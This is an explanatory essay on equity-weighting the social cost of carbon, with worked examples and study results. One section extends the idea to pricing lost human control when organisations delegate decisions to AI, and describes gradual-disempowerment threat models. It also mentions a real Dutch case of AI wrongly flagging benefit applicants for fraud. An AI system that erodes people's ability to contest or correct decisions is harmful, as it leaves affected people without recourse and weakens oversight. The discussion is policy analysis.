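# Equity weighting and the uneven distribution of lost human control

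## Pricing one act's share of harm, and whose loss counts more

Equity weighting is a way of adding up gains and losses that counts a dollar for more when a poor person gains or loses it than when a rich person does. Economists debate its use in the social cost of carbon (SCC), the estimated money value of the worldwide harm caused by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A similar question arises when an organisation hands a decision to an AI system and some people, who may have had little say to begin with, lose part of their say over it. If someone put a price on that loss, should the price be higher for people with little power?

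### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines the SCC in *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024) as the present money value of the net worldwide damage from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. "Net" means that any benefits of warming are subtracted from the losses. In principle the figure covers all effects, and EPA (2023) lists farm output, health, flood damage, energy supply, conflict, migration and ecosystem services. The agency concedes that in practice every estimate is partial, because the data and models omit some effects.

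To reach the number, economists project population and income, estimate how much an extra tonne would warm the planet, and translate the warming into money losses year by year. Then they discount later losses, which means reducing them to their value today. Over a century, a small change in the discount rate makes a large difference to that value. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives the example of $100 trillion of damage a hundred years from now. That damage is worth about $14 trillion today at a discount rate of 2 percent a year, but only about $5 trillion at 3 percent.

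US federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The journalist Lisa Friedman wrote in 2025 that policymakers weighed a rule's cost to an industry against the pollution's cost to society. Suppose a rule would prevent a million tonnes of emissions and cost industry $50 million. The rule looks well worth having at $190 a tonne, where the benefit is $190 million, but not at $7 a tonne, where the benefit is $7 million.

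Both of those prices have been official. The Obama administration used $42, the first Trump administration $7 or less, and the Biden administration $190. The Cato Institute traces much of the swing to the discount rate. The federal government now has no uniform figure. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies that have to quantify emissions not to put a money value on them, and to consider only effects inside the United States unless the law requires more. Thelim­it to domestic effects concerns standing, which is whether a person's gains and losses count at all. If a farmer in Bangladesh has no standing, her losses are left out however poor she is. The social cost of carbon survives at state level, where the Virginia governor's new energy plan includes language on it, as Pope (2026) reported in *What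 exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

A price per tonne also makes it possible to judge a single act. A car journey that emits a tenth of a tonne changes the temperature too little for anyone to detect, but at $190 a tonne it does $19 of harm, which the driver can weigh against what the journey is worth. In *The focus on emissions*, a part of his essay *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, the philosopher John Broome makes the general point that only a number, even a very rough one, lets people compare cutting emissions with other ways of doing good.

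Some philosophers argue that one person's emissions do no harm, because their effect on the weather is minuscule and an effect too small for anyone to notice has no moral weight. Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, answers that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. His *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024) include an estimate that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the response to climate change is very weak, and by about half a year if it is moderately strong. A 2023 reply, *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, objects that his argument proves too much and is hard to reconcile with his own defence of carbon offsets. This dispute is about whether an individual does wrong, and a regulator who decides about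 millions of tonnes at a time can use the price without settling it, so long as the harms of the separate tonnes add up.

### Why the same dollar can count for more

The SCC is in dollars, which measure well-being imperfectly because what people will pay for something depends partly on their wealth. But Broome defends dollars in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change* as a reasonable place to start, since the price a person will pay for something often indicates how much good she expects from it.

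A $100 parking fine may mean a week of thin meals for a household living on $20,000 a year, while a household on $200,000 barely notices it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Each extra dollar does less good than the one before because people spend their first dollars on what they need most. The elasticity of marginal utility, written η (eta), measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At η = 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, so a dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer household.

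An equity weight accounts for that difference by multiplying a gain or loss by a number that depends on how well off the person who bears it is. The weight equals one at a chosen reference income. If the reference is $200,000 and η is 1, the richer household's fine counts as $100 and the poorer household's as $1,000. Without weights, both count as $100. Leaving out the weights isn't neutral, because it assumes that a dollar is equally valuable to everyone, which few people believe about their own money.

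Economists already accept a version of this reasoning across time. The Ramsey formula, a standard way to set a discount rate, adds a rate of pure impatience to the product of η and the economy's growth rate. The second term is there because, as the Cato Institute explains, people in the future will probably be richer and a dollar will do less for them. An analyst who discounts this way but adds up today's losses without weights gives less weight to a dollar lost by someone richer in the future, but not to a dollar lost by someone richer today. The difference may be justified, but it needs some defence.

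### How people could lose control without a takeover

The loss that a price on AI decisions would have to capture is harder to see than a flood. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a slow process in which AI replaces people in work, culture and government, and people lose their influence over all three. No AI system has to seize control for this to happen. The paper's argument rests on the claim that large institutions serve people even moderately well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because institutions cannot run without people.

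About 60 percent of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. Workers spend their wages, so firms produce what workers want. If AI does the work, those wages stop, most people lose their influence over what firms produce, and strikes lose their force.

Culture has a cruder safeguard because ideas have always needed people to hold them. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, spread and select cultural works could keep such an ideology going without people who believe in it.

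The state needs its citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police who may refuse an order, and for officials who apply the law with some judgment. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, as an existing case where this need is weaker and the public takes less part in politics as a result. A government that taxed AI profits and used AI to run its police and offices would need its citizens even less.

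These losses reinforce one another. Firms that gain from automation can spend some of their gains lobbying for more automation. A state that supports displaced workers gains leverage over them because they depend on its payments. On this account, all of this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asked.

The argument relies on mechanism and historical analogy. It is more convincing about how people could gradually lose influence than about how fast this could happen, and Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure how far the process has gone.

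Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach and that would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. This requires a working loop of learning what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. For example, a woman whose housing benefit has stopped wants to pay her rent. If she cannot find out why the benefit stopped, or cannot reach anyone with the power to restart it, her loop is broken, regardless of what the office intended.

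Control in this sense belongs to particular people, so one group can have it while another in the same situation has lost it. When others make the decisions that govern our lives, control is our practical ability to shape, challenge and reverse those decisions. This is close to the idea of human agency in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026).

### A price for handing over one decision

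Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route to disempowerment in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another to AI systems. Each handover may be reasonable, because the system is faster or more accurate, but together they weaken the institutions through which people contest decisions. A manager who looks only at the next handover will see a saving and no measurable harm, much as a driver sees no measurable harm from the carbon emitted on one trip.

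The proposed per-delegation cost is a charge for the human control lost each time an organisation hands an AI system a decision that a person would have made. The charge could be money or a penalty in the AI system's own calculation of what to do. The organisation would delegate a decision when the benefit exceeded the charge.

Nobody publishes a cost for one act's share of the harm from lost human control, and there is no agreed unit for it, so any number is an illustration. Some existing charges and measures partly resemble such a cost.

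*Data governance* research comes close in form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out how many of an AI agent's actions a person should review. Let *a* be the share of actions that go unreviewed, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then:

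(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*)

When harm is a third of the review cost and spreads at the book's assumed rate, the cheapest arrangement leaves 78 percent of actions unreviewed. But *h* covers only harm from mistakes, so it is zero for a system that never errs, and the cheapest arrangement then has no human review. The woman with the housing claim would get correct decisions but have no way to contest them, and the formula would not count this as a loss.

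Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models a tax on AI use for a different harm, the decline of people's unaided ability to reason. The tax depends on the ratio of the reasoning that people can no longer check for themselves to the ability they have left, so it reflects how dependent society has already become. A per-delegation cost would probably need to reflect this too. But Meng's tax concerns people who use AI, and a claimant can lose control to a system she has never used. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses a "token tax" on the text that AI companies sell. This is also a charge per use, but it is meant to raise revenue and discourage waste.

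Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, counted cases of possible harm but did not price them. They examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. They distinguish this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so the low rate is weak evidence about the benefits system or the labour market.

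The comparison with carbon has two weak points. First, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but delegating the choice of a font has almost nothing in common with delegating the choice of who gets housing benefit. A usable cost would therefore need a schedule by type of decision. Second, a price per act can overlook how acts add up. Kaufman (2026), in *What economists just don't get about climate change*, criticises his own profession for asking how to cut the next ton most cheaply when the total in the atmosphere determines the warming, and when many advocates want to change the whole energy system. If control disappears mainly when a last appeal route closes or the last experienced caseworker leaves, a price based on the average delegation will not reflect the harm of the one that causes the loss. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also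 think harms to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. Losing the right to challenge a decision seems to be a harm of the same kind.

### One office, three losses

A hypothetical benefits office hands its eligibility decisions to an AI service. Senior officials, who used to change the rules by writing to their staff and hear from the same staff when a rule went wrong, now depend on a supplier for both. Caseworkers now approve decisions they used to make. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that they may end up with nominal authority over a decision but no real control over it, present mainly to take the blame. If the service sends them too many cases to confirm, they will start approving by habit. Claimants can no longer explain a missed appointment to someone who could overlook it. Chin and colleagues cite a real case from the Netherlands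 in which AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud.

Everyone in the example loses some control. Should a claimant's loss count for more than an official's?

The parking fine suggests that a loss of control should count more when the person had less control to begin with. The official still has a budget, a career and other decisions to make, while the claimant may have had no other influence over the institution that pays her rent. A control weight would reflect this difference by basing the equity weight on how much power a group already holds instead of on its income.

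The example of the fine may also mislead. A rich person who is fined loses their own money, but an official holds authority on behalf of others, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that the judgment of individual officials helps keep a state tied to its citizens. If the official's loss gets a low weight because officials are powerful, the total may undercount a loss that falls on the claimant.

Aggregate measures of human influence do not help to decide whose loss counts more. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as one number between 0 and 1, and they say that it leaves unresolved how influence is distributed among people. Suppose, for illustration, that the number is an average over a town of 1,000 residents who each score 0.60. It falls to 0.57 whether every resident loses 0.03 or 50 benefit claimants lose their entire score and nobody else loses anything. An unweighted per-delegation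 cost would be the same in both cases.

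## How to calculate an income-weighted social cost of carbon

One extra tonne of carbon dioxide costs billions of people with very different incomes small sums each. To weight the social cost of carbon by income, economists convert each person's loss into a loss of well-being, add up those losses, and convert the total back into dollars. Mistakes are easiest to make when comparing the result with the cost of a policy.

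### The losses before weighting

Modellers run a climate-economy model twice, once with the emissions they expect and once with an extra tonne, and record how much less people can consume in the second run. *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2007; revised journal version 2009) uses a model called FUND, which divides the world into 16 regions and runs year by year to 2300. It therefore produces thousands of losses, one for each region and year. Some are negative, because warming brings a few cold regions closer to the climate that suits their crops. For a weighted estimate, the modeller also needs a forecast of consumption per person in each region and year.

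An example with two people and a single year shows the method. One person has an income of $60,000 and loses $10. The other has an income of $20,000 and loses $5. The unweighted harm is $15, and the richer person bears two-thirds of it.

### From dollars to well-being

Azar and Sterner (1996), in *Discounting and Distributional Considerations in the Context of Global Warming*, criticised economists for adding up dollars in this way across whole countries and generations. Their remedy was a utility function, which gives a person's well-being, in arbitrary units, at each level of consumption. Economists usually choose this one:

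u(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here *c* is what the person consumes in a year, *u* is the resulting well-being, or utility, and η is the elasticity of marginal utility. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of *c* instead. The weight depends on the slope of the function, which is the extra utility from one more dollar:

u′(c) = c^(−η)

Constant elasticity means that when a person's consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of a further dollar falls by about η percent, whatever their starting income. This assumption is convenient, but the value of a further dollar may fall by a larger percentage between $2,000 and $4,000 than between $200,000 and $400,000.

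The modeller then needs a rule for combining people. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol use a utilitarian welfare function, which adds up everyone's utility:

W = Σₜ Σᵢ u(cᵢₜ) / (1 + ρ)^t

The sums run over every year *t* and every person *i*, and ρ is the rate of pure impatience, which reduces the weight on utility in later years. Within a year, a unit of utility counts the same whoever has it, so only η gives extra weight to a poor person's dollar. At η = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, and as η grows without limit, only the poorest person's consumption matters.

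A single number, η, therefore represents both how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer and how much a society minds inequality. Anthoff and colleagues see no logical reason why the two should be equal. Evidence on how people handle their own money, such as what they will pay to avoid a risk, can inform the choice of η but cannot settle it.

### The weight

A loss of one dollar costs a person with income *y* about y^(−η) units of utility. The same loss costs a person at the reference income, y_ref, about y_ref^(−η) units. The equity weight is the ratio between them:

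w = y^(−η) / y_ref^(−η) = (y / y_ref)^(−η)

The arbitrary units cancel, so nobody has to measure well-being. The minus sign turns the fraction upside down, so a lower income gives a higher weight.

*Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon* (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula with the median US income as the reference and η = 1.4, a value the US Office of Management and Budget suggested in 2023. In the two-person example, with $60,000 as the reference, the richer person's weight is 1. The poorer person has a third of the reference income, so her weight is 3^1.4, or 4.66. It would be 3 at η = 1 and 9 at η = 2.

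The weighted harm is then:

(1 × $10) + (4.66 × $5) = $33.3

The poorer person now bears 70 percent of the harm, although she lost half as many dollars.

At η = 1, equal percentage losses count equally. Azar and Sterner used this value and assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost both rich and poor countries 1.5 percent of income. That is $900 for someone on $60,000 and $300 for someone on $20,000, but after weighting, each loss counts as $900. They estimated a cost of $260 to $590 per tonne of carbon, or roughly $70 to $160 per tonne of carbon dioxide. This was 50 to 100 times the estimate from economist William Nordhaus's DICE model. The weights explain only part of the gap, since Azar and Sterner also used a lower discount rate and a more accurate model of the carbon cycle. They divided the world into just two regions, and Anthoff and colleagues value the paper more for its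 theory than for its numbers.

Weights can also correct, or overcorrect, for a model valuing deaths less in poorer regions. FUND prices a death at 200 times the average annual income of the region where it happens, so a death costs $12 million where people earn $60,000 and $4 million where they earn $20,000. With η = 1, a weight of 3 raises the cost of the death in the poorer region to $12 million, so the two deaths count equally. With η = 1.4, the death in the poorer region counts as $18.6 million. An analyst who gives every death the same price and then applies the weights adjusts for income twice. Anthoff and colleagues trace a general warning about this to the economist James Mirrlees, who noted in 1978 that estimated prices for things without a market may already reflect the distribution of income.

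### Adding up across regions and years

Future losses need no separate weight, because the formula can compare a future person with a reference person today. The full social cost of carbon for a reference region *x* is:

SCCₓ = Σₜ Σᵣ (cᵣₜ / cₓ₀)^(−η) × Dᵣₜ / (1 + ρ)^t

Dᵣₜ is the loss in region *r* in year *t*, cᵣₜ is average consumption there in that year, and cₓ₀ is average consumption in the reference region today.

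Suppose income in the poorer person's country doubles to $40,000 over 50 years, and someone there then loses $5. Relative to an income of $60,000 today, the weight is 1.5^1.4, or 1.76, so the loss counts as $8.82. We get the same result if we first discount the $5 for growth, as in the Ramsey formula, which gives $1.89, and then multiply by today's weight of 4.66. Also discounting for impatience at 1 percent a year would reduce the $8.82 to $5.36.

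The discount and the weight are parts of one fraction, so an analyst who calculates them separately can combine them wrongly. Anthoff and colleagues, including Tol, corrected an error of this kind in Tol's 1999 paper. Tol had converted each future loss into dollars of the average world citizen of that year. He should then have discounted it by the growth of average world income, but he used the growth of the region where the loss occurred. Poor regions usually grow faster than average in such projections, so their losses were discounted too heavily. In a scenario with fast growth and no discounting for impatience, the old method gives $26.2 per tonne of carbon and the corrected one gives $50.3. The unweighted figure is $26.3, so the error removed almost all of the effect of the weights.

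Analysts can also deliberately treat the two kinds of inequality differently. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, replace η with two numbers, one for differences between regions and one for differences over time, because empirical estimates of the two differ widely. To do so, they calculate, for each year, the income that would produce the same total utility if everyone had it. For the two people in the example, this is about $32,600 at η = 1.4, below their average of $40,000. Van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom (2023), in *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty*, base their discount rate on how fast this figure grows.

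If the parameter for differences between regions is zero, the equity weights disappear and only the discounting remains. Most economists use only discounting. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) examined a database of 515 studies with original estimates and found equity weights in fewer than 5 percent of the papers from 2020 to 2025.

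Models work with average incomes, which usually makes the weighted figure too low because the poorest people's losses get too little weight. If a model treated the two people as one region with an average income of $40,000, their joint loss of $15 would get a weight of 1.76 and count as $26.5 instead of $33.3. Anthoff and colleagues adjusted for income differences between countries inside each FUND region, and in the fast-growth scenario the figure with the US as the reference rose from $269 to $352 per tonne of carbon.

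The weight is also accurate only for small losses. If the poorer person lost $10,000, half her income, each dollar lost would hurt more than the one before, and her total loss of utility would be about 60 percent larger than the formula gives. For a similar reason, Zito Guerriero and colleagues warn against multiplying the cost of one tonne by a very large quantity of emissions.

### What the weighted dollars mean

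The $33.3 in the example is the loss that would do as much harm to the richer person alone as the two actual losses do together. If the poorer person's income is the reference instead, her weight becomes 1 and the richer person's falls to 0.215. The weighted total is then $2.15 plus $5, or about $7.1, which is the loss that would do the same harm to the poorer person alone.

Neither figure is more correct. Prest and colleagues compare choosing a reference to choosing a unit. Changing the reference multiplies every weighted gain and loss by the same number, just as switching from miles to kilometres does to every distance.

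The numbers can look very different all the same. In the fast-growth scenario, with η = 1 and no impatience, Anthoff and colleagues report these costs per tonne of carbon:

| Reference income | Weighted cost |
|---|---|
| United States | $269.4 |
| World average | $50.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $3.4 |

The US figure is 79 times the African one because, at η = 1, the two differ only by the ratio of the incomes. The unweighted $26.3 lies between them, so weighting raises the social cost of carbon only if the reference income is high enough.

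Anthoff and Emmerling report that Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce suggested in 1997 converting utility back into money at the average consumption of everyone alive today. They also allowed a society's dislike of inequality to differ from individuals' dislike of risk, and noticed the problem with averages over large regions. But their conversion gives a result in the dollars of an average world citizen, a unit few governments use in their accounts.

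Anthoff and colleagues recommend setting the reference income to the average income of the region that will use the figure, because that region's own costs then need no conversion. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, similarly criticize earlier methods for not valuing harm inside a country at that country's own values. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, applies equity weights in its official climate costs, and Prest and colleagues note that it takes German income as the reference.

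### Weighting the cost of a policy

The choice of reference is harmless only if the analyst weights a policy's costs in the same way as its benefits. If a measure would prevent both losses in the example and cost $20, whether its weighted benefits exceed its weighted cost depends on who pays.

| Who pays the $20 | Reference income | Harm prevented | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer person | None (unweighted) | $15 | $20 | Fails |
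| Richer person | $60,000 | $33.3 | $20 | Passes |
| Richer person | $20,000 | $7.1 | $4.3 | Passes |
| Poorer person | None (unweighted) | $15 | $20 | Fails |
| Poorer person | $60,000 | $33.3 | $93.1 | Fails |
| Poorer person | $20,000 | $7.1 | $20 | Fails |

Weighting reverses the conclusion when the richer person pays, whatever the reference income, and makes the measure look worse when the poorer person pays.

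An analyst who weights the harm but leaves the cost in ordinary dollars can reach the wrong decision. If the poorer person pays, the analyst will compare $33.3 of weighted harm with an unweighted $20 cost and approve the measure, although its weighted cost is $93.1. If the richer person pays and the analyst uses the poorer person's income as the reference, $7.1 of weighted harm will seem too small to justify the $20 cost, although the weighted cost is only $4.3.

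The same thing can happen with the FUND figures. Suppose Americans can prevent a tonne of carbon emissions for $100. This is well worth doing, since the harm is $269 in US-reference dollars, but an analyst who compares the $100 with the world-average figure of $50 will reject it. At the world-average reference, an American's dollar has a weight of about 0.19, so the weighted cost is $19, which is still below the $50 harm. Anthoff and colleagues chose a US reference partly to make this confusion less likely.

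That shortcut works only if the people who pay have the reference income. A rule that raises the cost of generating electricity may raise household bills, including those of poor households. In the example, the measure passes if the richer person pays the whole $20 but fails once the poorer person's share exceeds about $3.60, because each dollar she pays adds $4.66 to the weighted cost. The analyst therefore has to find out who pays as well as who is harmed, and Anthoff and colleagues concede that this can be hard when only total costs are available.

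## Which choices change the weighted carbon figure, and by how much

In the two-person example, weighting at η = 1.4 slightly more than doubled the harm, from $15 to $33.3. Prest and colleagues applied the same η to the whole world, and the social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold. That increase is larger because most climate damage falls on people far poorer than the median American, while two-thirds of the loss in the example fell on the person with the reference income. A modeller can get a much smaller or larger increase by choosing a different η, dividing the population differently, or adding up well-being under a different moral rule.

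### The size of η

Prest and colleagues used GIVE, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, one of three models behind the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $190 a tonne. Without weights, GIVE alone produces $185. They weighted losses country by country, with the US median income as the reference. More than nine in ten people in the world have less than that, so their losses get a weight above 1.

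To isolate the effect of the weights, they calculated the social cost of carbon twice with the same discounting, once with the weights and once with every weight set to 1.

| η | Weighted figure divided by unweighted figure |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 4 |
| 1.4 | Nearly 8 |
| 1.5 | About 10 |
| 2 | More than 25 |

These ratios barely change with the rate of impatience. They rise steeply with η because the weight is a power of the income ratio. A country with a tenth of the reference income has a weight of 10 at η = 1, 25 at η = 1.4 and 100 at η = 2. The effect would be much smaller for a rule that affected only Americans, because half would have weights above 1 and half below, so the increases and decreases would partly offset each other.

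The evidence is consistent with a wide range of values for η. *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2024) collects 435 estimates from 24 studies of public policies and survey answers. Some of the studies use economist Arthur Okun's thought experiment, in which someone carries money from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket. The more leakage people accept, the higher their η. If the giver has three times the recipient's income, a small transfer is worth making at η = 1 if at least a third of the money arrives, and at η = 2 if at least a ninth does.

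National tax systems mostly imply values of η between 1 and 2, but foreign aid implies values below 1. Del Campo and colleagues added estimates from aid projects that lost most of their money before it reached recipients. Several governments gave education aid to Zambia although about 90 percent of it leaked, which implies an η of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 given how much richer the donors were. This estimate assumes the donors knew about the leak.

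Inferring what governments should do from what they do is also a large step, and Del Campo and colleagues call the assumption behind it heroic. They find it ethically dubious to use one η at home and a lower one abroad, because that conflicts with treating all people as equals. Moral principles don't determine a single value either. One principle holds that it is always an improvement when a rich person gives up 1 percent of consumption and a poor person gains 1 percent. This requires an η above 2, while a weaker version requires only 1 or more. The review found little support for values above 3.

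### Why a higher η can also lower the figure

η sets the weight on losses in poor countries. It also sets the discount for future wealth, as in the Ramsey formula, and represents aversion to risk, so a higher η gives more weight to outcomes in which people end up poor.

Raising η increases both the weight on poor countries, which raises the weighted social cost of carbon, and the discount for future wealth, which lowers it. When Prest and colleagues raised η from zero, the weighted figure first fell because the discount had the larger effect, then rose once the weights did.

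Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide causes two losses some decades from now: $90 to a person who will then have $120,000 a year, and $10 to a person who will have $20,000. We weight both losses relative to an income of $60,000 today and leave out impatience. As η rises, the $90 loss counts for less because that person will be richer than the reference, while the $10 loss counts for more because the other person will be poorer. The weighted total is $100 at η = 0, $75 at η = 1, $81 at η = 1.4 and $113 at η = 2.

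At η = 1.4 and an impatience rate of 0.1 percent a year, the study's weighted social cost of carbon is more than $1,300 a tonne, about seven times the official $190. That ratio doesn't measure the effect of weighting, because the two figures also discount the future differently. With impatience at 1.5 percent, the weighted figure is $400, only about twice the official one, but the weights still multiply the unweighted figure by nearly 8. The unweighted figures must therefore be roughly $165 at the lower impatience rate and $50 at the higher one.

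Anthoff and Emmerling avoid the U-shape by using separate parameters for time and for regions. They set the first at 1.5, a common choice in discounting. For the second they chose 0.7, because studies of aid and of attitudes to inequality mostly suggest values below 1. With the discounting parameter fixed, the US as the reference and impatience at 1.5 percent a year, the figure rises steadily as the regional parameter increases. They ran two models, FUND and William Nordhaus's RICE, which divides the world into 12 regions. The results are in 2014 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, with the US as the reference:

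| Impatience per year | RICE, unweighted | RICE, weighted | FUND, unweighted | FUND, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $63.1 | $157.1 | $15.5 | $43.6 |
| 1.5% | $15.7 | $41.2 | $3.0 | $7.6 |
| 3% | $6.6 | $18.0 | $0.3 | −$0.6 |

In RICE, weighting multiplies the figure by about 2.5 to 2.7 at every rate of impatience. In FUND at a 3 percent rate, weighting turns a small cost into a small benefit. This can happen because FUND includes some gains from warming, and weights enlarge a poor person's gains by the same factor as her losses.

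A modeller who infers η from foreign aid might multiply the carbon figure by 2.5, while one who uses the value suggested by the US government might multiply it by 8. Some of that gap comes from the models, but much of it reflects a disagreement about how much a rich country should give up for people elsewhere.

### How finely the model divides people

Whether average incomes make the weighted figure too low depends partly on who bears the damage.

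Take the two people with incomes of $60,000 and $20,000 again, and suppose that a model treats them as one region with an average income of $40,000. The region loses 1 percent of its total income, or $800. At η = 1 and a reference of $60,000, the region's weight is 1.5 and the model counts the loss as $1,200. If we weight the two people separately, the answer depends on how they share the loss:

| How the loss falls | Richer person loses | Poorer person loses | Weighted harm |
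|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $600 | $200 | $1,200 |
| Equally | $400 | $400 | $1,600 |
| In inverse proportion to income | $200 | $600 | $2,000 |

Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, tested these three patterns on a world scale. They split each of the 12 regions in RICE into five income groups and called the result NICE. They then calculated the optimal carbon price, the price that maximises total well-being given both the damage and the cost of cutting emissions. To isolate the effect of inequality, they kept Nordhaus's values of η = 2 and 1.5 percent impatience.

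When damage was proportional to income, the optimal price hardly differed from that of the ordinary model. This makes sense because people in the model also paid for emission cuts in proportion to income, so the finer grouping affected costs and benefits alike. When everyone in a region lost the same amount, the price was much higher. When losses were inversely proportional to income, the price was about as high as in the ordinary model with the much lower discount rate of the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government. The distribution of damage can therefore matter as much as discounting, which was the subject of the most prominent dispute in climate economics, between Nordhaus and the review's author, Nicholas Stern.

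However, the comparison with Stern depends on the extreme assumption of inverse proportionality. In an example from Dennig and colleagues, one group earns $4,000 a year and another $40,000, and together they lose 5 percent of their income. Under inverse proportionality, the poorer group loses half its income and the richer group loses 0.5 percent. The limited evidence available when they wrote suggested that poor people lose a larger share of their income than rich people. But in one estimate for tropical storms, dollar losses still rose with income, though less than proportionally, which would put storms between the proportional and the equal pattern.

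Splitting the regions also shows that if losses are inversely proportional to income, the poorest fifth of Africans see no lasting growth even under the policy that the ordinary model recommends. Average consumption keeps rising in that model, so a policymaker could not see this in its results. Under the optimal policy in NICE, the poorest fifth in every region share in growth.

Dennig and colleagues tested whether governments could redistribute income instead and keep the lower carbon price. They added a flat tax on consumption to NICE and returned the revenue equally to everyone within each region. With equal losses, the tax had to reach 65 percent before the optimal carbon price fell to the ordinary model's level, even though they assumed the tax would not discourage anyone from working. They then tried transfers from the four richest regions to the other eight, but no amount lowered the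 price that far.

Anthoff and Emmerling found a much smaller effect when they accounted for differences between countries within each region. The weighted figure fell from $41.2 to $39.5 in RICE and from $7.6 to $7.0 in FUND. They left out inequality within countries and assumed that losses are proportional to income.

The two-person region helps explain why the figure fell. With proportional losses, the regional average gives the correct total only at η = 1. At η = 0.7, the value Anthoff and Emmerling used between regions, the average is too high, at $1,063 instead of $1,032. At η = 1.4 it is too low, at $1,411 instead of $1,531. Prest and colleagues, who used 1.4, therefore expect weights within countries to raise their figure further.

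Even GIVE doesn't calculate all its damage by country. It estimates farm losses, which make up 45 percent of its unweighted total, for only 16 world regions (Eser, Matthey and Bünger 2025, *Handbuch Umweltkosten*). It does estimate heat deaths, which make up another 49 percent, by country.

The figure also depends on how inequality changes over the century. van der Ploeg and colleagues calculate a social cost of carbon of $125 a tonne for 2020 when they ignore inequality within each generation. It falls to $81 if inequality declines and rises to $213 if inequality grows. When inequality declines, poor people's incomes grow faster than average, so more of the people who suffer later damage will be well off, and the model discounts that damage more heavily. When inequality grows, many people never become much richer, so there is less reason to discount their losses.

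### The moral rule

So far we have assumed that a unit of well-being counts the same whoever has it. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more morally the worse off the recipient is, even after allowing for the fact that a dollar does more for a poor person. They therefore weight twice, once to convert dollars into well-being and once to give priority to people with less well-being.

Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that η = 1 and the poorer person's dollar has a weight of 3. Suppose also that the moral priority of a unit of well-being halves whenever a person's well-being doubles. We then have to choose the income at which well-being is zero, because otherwise we can't say that one person has twice as much of it as another. The weight on the poorer person's dollar rises from 3 to 4.1 if that income is $1,000 a year, and to 7.8 if it is $10,000. Ordinary equity weights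 need no zero point, since the units of well-being cancel.

Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon*, applied a prioritarian rule in RICE and found substantial differences from the usual approach, which adds up well-being and discounts it over time. But they also dropped the time discount, so we can't attribute the whole difference to priority for the worse off.

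Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, have the opposite effect because they give more weight to richer people's well-being. They multiply each person's well-being by the inverse of the extra well-being that person gets from one more dollar. At η = 1.4, a dollar adds 4.66 times as much to the well-being of the poorer person in our example, so her well-being gets 1/4.66 of the richer person's weight. Each dollar then counts the same for both people, and the weighted harm returns to $15.

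Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, gives several reasons for using such weights. Negishi proved in 1960 that they lead a model to the outcome of a competitive market, which makes that outcome easier to compute. They also keep the model's optimal policy from including enormous transfers from rich to poor regions, which modellers considered politically unrealistic. Finally, they produce a single global carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in dollars. Nordhaus has defended the procedure as an algorithm for simulating markets and said that it has no moral force if the existing distribution of wealth is unacceptable.

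That defence works for predicting what markets would do, but not for advising on the best policy, because the weights then imply that well-being is worth more in rich countries. The weights also make the model inconsistent, because it still discounts for future wealth but ignores differences in wealth today. Dennig and colleagues dropped Negishi weights for a related reason. With these weights, the result doesn't depend on which region suffers the damage. Instead, they directly barred the model from making transfers.

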